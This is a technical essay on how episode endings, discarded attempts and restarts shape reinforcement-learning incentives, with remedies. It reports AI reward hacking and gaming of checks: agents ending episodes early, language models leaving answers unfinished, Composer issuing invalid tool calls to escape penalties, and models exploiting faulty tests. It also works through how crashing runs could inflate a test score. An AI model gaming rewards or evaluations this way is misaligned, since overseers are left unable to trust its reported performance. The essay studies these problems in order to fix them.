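Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform using the positive formula with a discriminator that learned nothing. They trained a simulated hopper with a discriminator that output 0.5 for every step. Every step earned the same positive reward and an episode ended when the hopper fell, so the hopper could earn more only by staying up. It scored about 1,000 points on the original task, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

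The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in one task and push one block next to another in a second task. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. The agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations until the researchers corrected how they handled the ends of episodes.

Kostrikov and colleagues also examined adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). This reward is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so D is low. At D = 0.1, the agent receives a reward of −2.20 per step and can limit its losses by ending the episode. The researchers report that agents commonly do this instead of imitating the expert.

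Their remedy is to learn a reward for the time after the ending. When an episode terminates, the software adds an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. An extra input tells the discriminator that this is the absorbing state, and the discriminator learns how typical it is of the expert and of the agent. The return from the last step of the episode is then

r_final + γr_a + γ²r_a + … = r_final + γr_a/(1 − γ)

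where r_a is the learned reward in the absorbing state. If D is 0.5 everywhere, the agent earns 0.693 points per step before and after the ending, so it has no reason to hurry or delay. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state is untypical of the expert and falling becomes unattractive. If the expert soon reaches a goal, the absorbing state is typical of the expert and finishing becomes attractive.

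Kostrikov and colleagues found that calculating the infinite sum directly was much less stable than estimating it by bootstrapping. *RAPID* (2025), which applies a related method to high-speed drone navigation, reports the opposite. The better choice may therefore depend on the algorithm and on how often episodes end.

### Endings that can mean success or failure

Kostrikov and colleagues' method uses the same absorbing state whether an episode ends in success or failure. Jena and colleagues argue that the rewards after the ending can then hide the difference between a good ending and a bad one. With γ = 0.99, those rewards add up to 99 times r_a, the reward for each step in the absorbing state, while the reward for the final move, which distinguishes the two endings, counts only once.

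They tested this in five small gridworlds, using 1,000 runs by a trained expert as demonstrations. Empty and DoorKey end early only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure: the agent opens a door of the wrong colour in GoToDoor, opens the blue door before the red one in RedBlueDoors, or touches lava in DistShift. The success rates were as follows:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
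|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit, confirming that the agents were avoiding the ending. The other differences are less certain because each figure comes from only three training runs, with 20 test episodes each. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm. This version learned slowly even in the two gridworlds where success was the only ending, so confusion between endings may not explain all of its failures.

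Jena and colleagues call log D − log(1 − D) a neutral reward and argue that it removes the biases towards ending and prolonging an episode. In their proof, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert action and −R for any other, so following the expert to the end earns more than looping or stopping early.

But this shows only that an agent able to copy the expert perfectly should do so. An agent that chooses the expert's action on 30% of its steps loses an average of 0.4R per step, so it still gains by ending the episode. The agents in these small gridworlds evidently improved beyond that stage, but agents in harder tasks may not.

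### Shifting the reward in driving and robot-arm tasks

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) uses AIRL to train simulated road users to behave like real ones. A vehicle's episode ends if it collides or leaves the road. The discriminator usually classifies simulated driving correctly, which makes the average reward negative, so agents often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible.

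In earlier work, the researchers had added 5 points to every reward. This makes a step's reward positive only if D is above about 0.7%, so a more accurate discriminator can make surviving unattractive again. They therefore replaced the fixed offset with one that they recalculate in each round of training:

offset = target average reward − current average reward

The two offsets were compared on an existing driving model, with seven training runs for each. On one set of traffic recordings, the share of vehicles that collided fell from 1.38% to 0.70%. On another, the rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 1.09% to 0.67%. A greater reward for surviving also discourages careless driving, so these lower rates do not show that the earlier collisions were deliberate.

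Adding a positive constant to the reward encourages survival by changing which policy has the highest return, although Konstantinidis and colleagues write that it doesn't alter the best behaviour as judged by the discriminator. In their tests, the simulated road users generally drove more safely as the target average reward rose from 1 to 39, but beyond some point their positions matched the real traffic less well.

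Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, fine-tune a large robot-control model using a reward learned from demonstrations. Their simulated episodes end when the robot arm succeeds, so with a positive reward, an agent could keep collecting reward by never finishing the task. To prevent this, they describe capping the learned reward and subtracting its maximum, which makes the reward negative at every step.

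Each shift suits its task because the researchers know whether an ending is a failure or a success. In the driving simulation, the agent can end an episode only by failing, so the reward should favour survival. The robot arm's episode ends when it succeeds, so its reward should favour finishing. Neither shift would be safe in GoToDoor, where a positive reward discourages the agent from opening any door and a negative one encourages it to open the nearest.

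*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a related error in agents that learn to reach goals without demonstrations. The method estimates how likely an action is to lead to a goal from the states that followed that action in earlier runs. If a failure ends a run early and the method leaves out the lost time, it overestimates the chance of reaching the goal. Correcting the estimates to account for the probability of survival improved survival and success in navigation and movement tasks.

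### When the ending rule supplies the answer

An ending rule can also make a poor learned reward look good. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any positive constant reward teaches the agent to balance it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so any negative constant gives the agent a reason to get there quickly. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, a learned reward can solve such tasks by getting "a single bit" right, namely its sign.

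The hopper trained with an uninformative discriminator benefited in this way. Jena and colleagues found the same with a constant negative reward, which gave a 100% success rate in Empty without any demonstrations. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest of four doors, which was the right one in 25% of cases according to the paper's text and 38% according to its results table. Training with a constant reward is a useful check because it shows how much of an agent's score comes from the ending rule alone.

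*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks designed to reveal a bias towards ending or prolonging episodes. In both, an agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early by moving to a third. Every state gives a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to keep alternating in the first task and stop early in the second.

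Three implementations of GAIL were each trained 15 times with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert in the version of the task where the agent should continue the episode, but did worse than random in the version where it should end it. The third did the reverse. All three were meant to implement the same algorithm, but a benchmark with only one version of the task would have made some look excellent and others useless.

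Learning a reward for the absorbing state corrects the bias, but the rule for ending episodes still carries information about the task. According to the documentation for the imitation library, the correction only lets different algorithms exploit that information equally well. A researcher who wants to know what an agent learned from the demonstrations still has to prevent the ending from revealing what the task rewards.

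### Endings in learning from human preferences

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed this information from their experiments, which used eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the one in which better things happened. A neural network learned a reward that fitted their choices, and the agent trained on that reward.

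"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that endings such as a death or a fall "encode information about the task" even when the agent cannot see the reward. In the robot tasks, a penalty that the agent had to learn about replaced these endings. In Atari, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, but the game still reset, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. However, the paper's list of Atari settings still includes ending episodes at each lost life, so the exact set-up is somewhat uncertain.

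The people comparing Atari clips therefore had to convey that dying is bad. They were instructed to count a visible death as "definitely bad" but to treat play just after an unseen death as average. They were also told to ignore how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached.

These instructions should discourage most deaths, but they could miss an exploit like the one in Road Runner, where dying leads to many easy points later. A clip lasting less than two seconds can show the death or some of the points, but probably not the death and all the points that follow. Comparing such clips shows whether a death is worse than other short events, but gives little information about whether the penalty outweighs everything an agent can gain by repeating a level.

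Comparing clips of equal length also leaves undetermined the constant that can be added to every reward. If every clip lasts 25 steps, adding b to the reward at each step raises every clip's total by 25b and doesn't change how the clips compare. The unknown constant may then determine whether agents that can end their episodes early try to survive.

Freire and colleagues observed this problem when they tested an implementation of preference learning on their two tasks. All clips of the same length had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and the agent matched the expert in some training runs but did no better than random in others.

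### Fixed-length episodes and their costs

A more general solution is to make every episode last the same number of steps, so that a fallen hopper stays on the ground until time runs out. Because falling no longer shortens the episode, a constant in the reward cannot make falling attractive, and the agent can no longer learn what to avoid from the episode's length.

seals, a collection of environments for testing learned rewards, includes adapted versions of standard robot tasks without informative endings. seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* also offers Atari games with episodes of constant length, but notes that most of them still show the score on the screen. An agent might therefore learn about the reward from the score even when it learns nothing from the ending.

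The main objection to fixed-length episodes is that they waste training time. If a hopper falls after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, 95% of the data shows a robot that can no longer do anything useful. According to the imitation library's documentation, variable lengths tend to speed up training because more of the data comes from situations where the agent's actions still matter. Changing the length may also be impractical. In criticising the absorbing-state method, Jena and colleagues point out that researchers cannot always modify the environment they are using.

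Fixed episode lengths also discard information that a designer may legitimately want to use. *TW-CRL* (2025) learns a reward from demonstrations and from the agent's own successes and failures, which it tells apart by episode endings. For tasks without such endings, the paper suggests an extension that sorts runs by their total reward, but designers who learn a reward from demonstrations often have no such score.

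Hiding the information in an episode's ending is most wasteful for someone building a working robot, who already knows that falling is bad and has little reason to keep this from the agent. Someone comparing algorithms has more reason to hide it, because an informative ending can make an algorithm that learned nothing look successful. For this reason, the imitation library by default blocks training of GAIL, AIRL and preference-learning agents on episodes of varying length.

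Its documentation allows an exception when the ending reveals little about how to do a difficult task. One example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. The ending shows that the robot should stay upright, but not how to solve the cube. According to the documentation, researchers should still disclose prominently that the ending gives the agent some help.

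## Discarded attempts and restarts in language-model training and testing

When a language model is trained to solve maths problems or repair software, some of its attempts never reach an answer. The model may reach its length limit, a tool may time out, or the computer running the task may crash. Trainers must decide whether to count such an attempt as a failure or discard it. Discarding it often seems fairer, but the model may then score higher by not finishing attempts it would otherwise fail.

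### Scoring attempts in groups

Many such models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores them, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

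Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains two correct ones, four wrong ones and two that hit the length limit. Trainers can score the unfinished answers as failures, leave them out of the update but keep them in the group average, or leave them out of both. The table shows the advantages under each rule. The last column shows how one training step changes a toy model that chooses directly between the three outcomes and starts with 25% of its answers unfinished.

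| Unfinished answers | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Share unfinished after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 22.2% |
| Count in the average only | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 25.1% |
| Do not count at all | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 26.1% |

Under the last rule, unfinished answers become more common even though training never rewards them. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes wrong answers less likely, the probability they lose moves to the other outcomes, including unfinished answers.

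The result depends on how hard the problem is. If the group had four correct answers and two wrong ones, the share of unfinished answers would fall to 22.0% under the same rule, because the share of correct answers would grow. The toy model therefore learns to leave more answers unfinished on hard problems and fewer on easy ones, which is how the agent in the earlier example raised its measured success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. If every finished answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change, so the shift comes from problems that the model sometimes solves.

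### Why trainers leave attempts out

An answer that hits the length limit may still contain good reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that punishing such answers can give a model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. The researchers therefore excluded them from the update, a step they call overlong filtering. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 30% to 36%.

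They also introduced a graded length penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily until it reaches 1 point at 20,480 tokens:

penalty = (length − 16,384) / 4,096

An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point for its length. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a correct answer just under the limit still scores about 0, which is more than a short wrong answer scores. Unlike filtering alone, the penalty creates an incentive to finish within the limit. Adding it raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, but the researchers added their techniques one after another, so the gains do not measure what each technique would achieve alone.

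*VL Norm* (2025) compared filtering out overlong answers with a graded length penalty on Countdown, a number puzzle, and found that neither helped. Filtering produced the longest answers, "likely because overlong responses receive no penalty once masked". The graded penalty produced the shortest, which the paper says limited both exploration and performance.

For agents that use tools, filtering can also remove unearned rewards. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained on about 4,500 software-repair tasks. Its trainers excluded every run that reached the limit on text or steps, or took longer than 20 minutes to generate. An agent can fix a bug in its first ten steps, fail to detect the fix, and change unrelated files until the run is cut off, yet still pass the tests. Rewarding that run would reinforce the pointless changes. In a comparison on a smaller model, filtering prevented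 or delayed a collapse in reward.

This rule encourages an agent with a working repair to submit it. But an agent that predicts its repair will fail may be penalized less if it runs out of time, since a submitted failure can receive a negative advantage. Exploitation of this rule is only a predicted risk. During training, DeepSWE wrote less per step and took more steps per run, which Together AI interprets as a shift towards reasoning across steps. The average number of steps would also rise if more runs continued to the step limit, so it would be useful to check the share of runs that hit each limit.

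Equipment failures are another argument for discarding attempts. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model whose training process initially counted missing files and mismatched software tools as the model's own failures, although they revealed nothing about its code. The developers then allowed retries only for errors on a fixed list of system failures. Any other failure to run still counted against the model's answer, so the model could not generally escape a bad score by crashing the program.

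### Answers that grow towards the limit

The three rules in the table are also the ones that He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on groups of 16 answers with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In a related training run with the same limit, about 40% of answers were too long at the start. Overall accuracy is the product of two quantities:

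overall accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers

When unfinished answers counted as failures, the model first improved by finishing more often, but the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply early in training. When unfinished answers did not count at all, finished answers became more accurate, but the model finished less often and its overall accuracy declined. He and colleagues write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". Keeping unfinished answers in the group average gave results between the two.

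The filtered model was more accurate on the answers it finished, but when the limit was raised to about 32,000 tokens, giving it room to finish, all three versions reached the same AIME accuracy. He et al. suggest that the growing number of discarded answers may have left too little data to learn from.

The researchers had worried that penalizing long answers would stop a model from reasoning at length later. But in a related run, the penalty cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while AIME accuracy stayed comparable, and answers grew longer again once the researchers raised the limit. They therefore count unfinished answers as failures in their final training recipe.

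In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme version of the same result. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with PPO, which scores each answer by its reward minus the reward predicted by a second network, the critic. When they excluded unfinished answers from the training of both networks, finished answers improved but the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. When they kept the unfinished answers in, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

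The best results came from excluding unfinished answers from the model's update but not from the critic's. A worked example shows why this helps. Suppose that half of all answers finish, that 60% of those are correct and earn 1 point, and that all other answers earn nothing. A critic trained on everything predicts 0.3. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.7 and a finished wrong answer one of −0.3, so finished answers have an average advantage of

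0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.3

Training therefore encourages finishing. A critic trained only on finished answers, however, predicts 0.6. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a finished wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The average over finished answers is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0, so finishing in itself brings no benefit.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues prove a general version for a critic that predicts perfectly. If both networks ignore unfinished answers, the update follows the gradient of

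expected reward, given that the answer finishes

This quantity can keep rising while the model finishes less and less often. Training the critic on every answer restores the incentive to finish, if finished answers earn more on average. Some instability remained after this change, with a burst of unfinished answers and a drop in reward near step 160.

GRPO has no critic, but keeping unfinished answers in the group average serves much the same purpose. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains models to research questions with tools, does this with void attempts. They lower the average used to judge the other attempts, but the model doesn't learn from them directly.

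*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that filtering out more truncated answers made answers grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. Filtering 30% of them produced nearly the same growth as filtering all of them. The most stable method excluded a truncated answer only if it was not incorrect and did not repeat itself, so a model could no longer escape a penalty by repeating text until it reached the limit.

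Together, these experiments are good evidence that discarding unfinished answers can make them more common, but weaker evidence that a model runs over the limit on purpose. Longer reasoning may simply be more accurate when it finishes, in which case training would lengthen the answers and more of them would be truncated as a side effect. If the model were using the limit to avoid failures, truncation should rise most on problems it usually gets wrong, which cannot be checked from averages over all problems.

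### Results in favour of filtering

Other researchers filtered unfinished attempts without causing this problem. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which had agents work on scientific software, the average reward with filtering rose from 0.487 to 0.914 and the share of truncated attempts fell from 28.9% to 2.3%. Without filtering, the reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then fell to 0.078, while the share of truncated attempts rose from 29% to 39%. The comparison is not exact because the two training runs started with different rewards, but it shows that a model can learn to finish even when not finishing has no direct penalty.

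The length limit also matters. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering at four stages of training in mathematics. Filtering clearly helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where He and colleagues had found no lasting benefit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the unfiltered model did better and wrote shorter answers. The paper's explanation is that a tight limit cuts off more good answers than a generous one, so punishing them all adds a lot of noise.

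Results for software agents conflict. *SWE-Master* (2026) applied DeepSWE's filtering to a different model, and the reward declined until training collapsed. The researchers attribute the difference to their harder tasks and to having first trained the model on many long examples. Their own reward rule led to steady improvement and longer runs.

Training can also collapse after filtering without any exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers were legitimately long and regularly reached the length limit. Filtering discarded most of the data, leaving too few answers in each group to compare, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stopped. Raising the limit solved the problem. A trainer who sees progress stall should check how many attempts the filter removes before concluding that the model has learned to avoid being scored.

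### Broken tool calls and quick deaths

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reports a more clearly deliberate case. Its model Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, instructions that other software must be able to interpret. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* explains that the trainers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

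The account fits the definition of deliberate failure well, because the broken calls occurred where failure was likely and a model that regularly uses tools can presumably avoid making them. However, the account is the company's own interpretation of its model. Comparing broken calls on easy and hard tasks, before and after the change, would show how strong the pattern was.

In a second case, Composer avoided work that could be penalized. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a commentary on Cursor's account, the reward penalized unwanted edits, and Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Its editing rate fell sharply. Nothing restarted in this case, but Composer could not lose points for code it never wrote.

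Language models can also learn to end an episode early to limit their losses, as the simulated wolf did by running into rocks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models to move around small text-based grids. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the surrounding water. The agent lost 1 point per step, and reaching either the goal or the water ended the episode.

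Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained with GRPO in groups of four attempts. They learned to head for the water because an attempt that ended there quickly scored better than one that wandered until time ran out. Using a version of GRPO that also compares individual steps did not change the result.

Lack of skill also contributed. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. One training run of a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs at that size did not do so reliably. The incentive therefore reinforced a mistake, and a model that never found the goal had no better result to compare with falling in the water.

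### What a restart is worth in a test

When researchers test a finished model, a free restart can raise its score without any improvement in its ability. If a model solves a task on 30% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in three is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

A score that counts the best of three tries would therefore be 65.7%, more than double the score for one try.

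That figure is an upper limit for a set of tasks with an average success rate of 30%. If the model always solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 70, extra tries add nothing. Real results fall in between. With one try at each problem, DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a test based on repairs to real software. With 16 tries at each, it solved 71.0% at least once. If it had had a 42.2% chance of solving every problem on each try, it would have solved over 99.9%.

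Best-of-several scoring also assumes that someone can tell which try succeeded. DeepSWE scored 59% when a selection system had to choose one of its 16 repairs without seeing the official result. The system combined a trained model's judgement with additional tests written by another model. All three figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so comparing one model's 59% with another's result from a single try would be misleading.

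An agent can turn a single-try test into a best-of-several test if the evaluators repeat every run that crashes. Suppose that they allow two repeats, and that an agent with a 30% success rate crashes the software whenever it is about to fail. Its score rises to 65.7%, although the evaluators intended to replace only runs spoiled by faulty equipment. If it recognises only half of its coming failures, it crashes on 35% of tries, and its score is

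0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35²) = 0.442

The agent gains nothing by restarting if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one, because restarting at random leaves its chance of success at 30%. A mistaken belief that restarting helps, like Claude's during its Pokémon blackouts, does not raise the score either.

These calculations predict how much an agent could gain but don't measure what agents do. Composer's broken tool calls make the risk plausible, but they appeared during training, where repeated updates could reinforce them. In a single test, an agent would have to have learned the habit in training or work out the rule for repeats during the test.

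### Instructions and permission to give up

An agent may be less likely to cheat or crash if it has an acceptable way to stop. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested this in three settings where the model could not honestly complete the whole task. In two of them, the model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong. In the third, it had to submit answers to several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The researchers told the models they could abandon a programming problem or skip a task they could not solve.

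The models from OpenAI and xAI exploited far less when they were allowed to give up. For the other models, this permission had no effect or slightly increased exploitation. It worked better with the empty file, where the exploitation rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model, than on the programming problems. A blank file is an obvious reason to stop, but when a test is wrong, it may be unclear whether the fault is in the test or the model's own program.

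The researchers also told the models not to use the exploit available in each of their eight settings. This reduced exploitation by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated to begin with. In a setting where models could reach a sales target by recording invalid sales, exploitation fell almost to zero. It again fell less in the programming settings. The researchers point out that developers usually do not know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such specific instructions for real use.

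*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a smaller effect from prompts that drew attention to whether a solution was valid. Its machine-learning tasks contained deliberately planted, optional shortcuts, and it classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The prompts lowered that rate by 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid, so lack of understanding cannot explain all of the reward hacking.

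Stating the goal can help too. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat race where an agent could collect points by moving back and forth over one tile without completing a lap. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score for real progress rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A version of the model trained to reason at length scored 48.42 without that instruction. In a separate experiment, they trained models with a prompt that encouraged them to explore and question the obvious move. The models explored more at first but settled on the same unsafe shortcut.

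Neither Çağatan and Zhao's experiments nor the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* test whether an agent fails in order to get a restart. The programming settings come closest, because the model has three turns to pass the tests and sees the results after each. But the number of turns is fixed, so the model can't get more by crashing.

The effect of an option to give up during training would depend on its reward. If success earns S, failure earns F and giving up earns G, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above

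(G − F) / (S − F)

If success scores 1 point, failure −1 and giving up 0, a model maximizes its expected score by giving up whenever its estimated chance of success is below 50%. This creates the same incentive as allowing it to discard attempts that are likely to fail. If giving up scores the same as failing, stopping early never improves the score. Scoring giving up slightly better than failing, at −0.9, would lower the threshold to a 5% chance of success.

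Even a well-chosen reward for giving up does not reduce the reward for an undetected exploit. A program written to pass a faulty test still earns the full point, so training would favour it over both honest failure and giving up.

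## Methods for closing the loopholes

A delivery robot has just dropped off a parcel at the far end of a warehouse. If it drives back to the depot, it loses 0.1 points per step for 40 steps, or 4 points in total. If it gets stuck instead, it loses 1 point and staff carry it to the depot, where the next parcel is waiting. Getting stuck therefore saves 3 points. The carry takes 60 steps, because someone has to walk over first, but the learning algorithm skips that time.

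A designer could change the penalty, where the robot restarts, the treatment of time or the reward. The table shows what the robot earns after each change, between dropping off the parcel and starting its next trip.

| Rule | Driving back | Getting stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | −4 | −1 |
| Getting stuck costs 5 points | −4 | −5 |
| Staff free the robot but leave it where it got stuck | −4 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
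| Each step of the carry costs 0.1 points | −4 | −1 − 6 = −7 |
| The only reward is 10 points for a delivery followed by an unaided return | 10 | 0 |

Driving is the better choice under each of the new rules, at least for a single trip.

### Raising the penalty

A designer who knows the largest possible benefit of a restart can set a penalty that outweighs it. In this warehouse, a penalty of 4 points seems to be enough. If the owner adds an extension that takes 60 steps to drive back from, the agent loses 6 points driving back, and even a penalty of 5 is too small.

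The threshold of 4 also leaves out the value of the time saved. Suppose each delivery earns 20 points and the robot loses 4 points on the drive out and 4 on the drive back. A robot that drives both ways earns 12 points in 80 steps, or 0.15 per step. With a penalty of 5, a robot that gets stuck after every delivery earns 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 points in the 40 steps that the algorithm counts, or 0.275 per step. If the robot maximizes its long-run average reward per step, the penalty has to exceed 10 to make getting stuck worse than driving back.

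A larger penalty also punishes accidents, which can make a robot too cautious. In the simulated-robot experiments, a higher penalty for resets usually reduced falls but sometimes increased them, and a huge penalty in Road Runner did not stop the agent from dying. Penalties don't work against discarded attempts, because trainers who discard a run also discard its penalty.

### Restarting where the failure happened

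If staff free the robot and leave it where it got stuck, getting stuck no longer shortens the trip, no matter how long the drive is. The task also continues, so the robot cannot end its losses by failing. In a game where dying restores the coins, the designer would also have to keep collected coins from reappearing.

The main risk of leaving a robot where it collided is that it gets stuck again straight away and learns little from repeating the same mistake. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After a collision, the robot stayed where it was and kept the same goal. The software moved it to a new random position only when it had reached the goal, run out of time or used up a fixed number of collisions.

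Robots learned faster with a limit of two collisions than with a reset after every collision. They reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps. Their final success rate was 96% instead of 93% in the training environment and 80% instead of 74% in an unfamiliar one. With a limit of 50 collisions, robots did worse than those that restarted after every collision. The researchers think many near-identical collisions crowded out more useful experience.

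This is good evidence that restarting in place doesn't have to slow learning. It is weaker evidence about deliberate failure, because the algorithm treated every collision as a termination with a penalty of 10 points, so the robots had no incentive to crash under either rule.

### Charging for the time a recovery takes

The learning algorithm can also count the steps between a failure and the restart. If recovery takes τ steps, the target for the action that caused the failure becomes

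r_fail + γ^(1+τ) V_next

so a longer recovery makes the failure less attractive. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, used this formula to train a racing car one-tenth of full size. After each crash, a fixed controller backed the car away from the wall and driving resumed.

Apart from the explicit penalty for crashing, the car loses a fraction 1 − γ^τ of the value it expects after recovering, where γ is the discount factor and τ is the number of steps recovery takes. The average recovery took 38 steps and γ was 0.99, so a crash removed about 32% of that value. The car would lose all of it if the crash were treated as a termination, which Honda and colleagues call a hidden collision penalty, and none of it if recovery were treated as instantaneous.

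They compared these treatments on three simulated tracks, with five training runs each and ten test drives per run. The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a crash. Their full method also used reward centering, as some of the earlier simulated-robot experiments did.

| Treatment of a crash | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 70% | 87% | 73% |
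| Instantaneous recovery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery time counted, without reward centering | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Recovery time counted, with reward centering | 3% | 30% | 33% |

Ignoring recovery time made the cars drive recklessly. Counting it without centering still led to more crashes on two tracks than training the cars to treat a crash as final. Crashing was probably a tolerated risk rather than a goal, because recovery did not move the car anywhere useful. The full method also improved a second algorithm, soft actor-critic, but only on two of the three tracks.

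For the delivery robot, a time penalty removes the incentive to get stuck only if the crew takes more than 30 steps to carry it. If the crew takes 20 steps, the robot loses 1 + 2 = 3 points by getting stuck, which is still less than it loses by driving. A designer who objects to the robot using a fast crew for transport has to penalize the use of the crew's time as well.

Discounting alone can even have the wrong effect, because a long recovery also postpones any losses that the robot expects afterwards.

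### Rewarding the finished task

Rewarding the robot only for completed deliveries removes the step penalty that made the drive home unattractive. But if the robot earns its 10 points at the drop-off, it can still get stuck afterwards to reach the next parcel sooner, making 20 deliveries instead of 10 in 800 counted steps. If a delivery is complete only when the robot has returned unaided, it earns no points for a delivery when it gets stuck on the way back.

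Scoring every unfinished attempt as a failure, whatever stopped it, closes the loophole of discarded attempts. Cursor's fix for invalid tool calls followed this principle, but few controlled comparisons exist.

The disadvantage is that an untrained robot may almost never finish a delivery, so it has little to learn from. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides agents with a few demonstrations in tasks that reward only success, because exploration alone is often impractical there. A designer who adds intermediate rewards instead has to follow the shaping rules described earlier, or the robot may find a new way to earn reward by failing.

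### Agents that reset themselves

Outside a simulator, someone has to carry out each reset, so researchers have tried to make robots do it themselves. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, such as pushing a puck to a goal. The reset policy earns reward for returning everything to a starting position.

Before each forward action, the software checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the software cancels the action and lets the reset policy take over, which is called an early abort. When a successful reset earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the estimate is roughly the probability of getting back to the start. An outside "hard" reset happens only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

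In simulation, this method eventually matched ordinary training on the puck task with half as many hard resets. With a robot running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training and earned considerably more reward. In a small grid, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. The method could not prevent every hard reset, because an agent has to experience a dangerous state, or a similar one, before learning to avoid it.

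Sharma and colleagues later tested several such methods on six harder simulated tasks, with an outside reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. A robot arm trained by alternating between a forward and a reset policy closed a door in every test, matching one trained with frequent resets. With a peg insertion task, none of the methods succeeded in more than 2% of tests, while the agent trained with frequent resets succeeded every time. The researchers suggest that agents without resets drift away from the states they need to practise in. This drift also helped agents handle unfamiliar starting positions. When tests of a task of arranging objects on a table began from such positions, two self-resetting methods lost 2% and 14% of their performance, compared with 37% for the agent trained with frequent resets.

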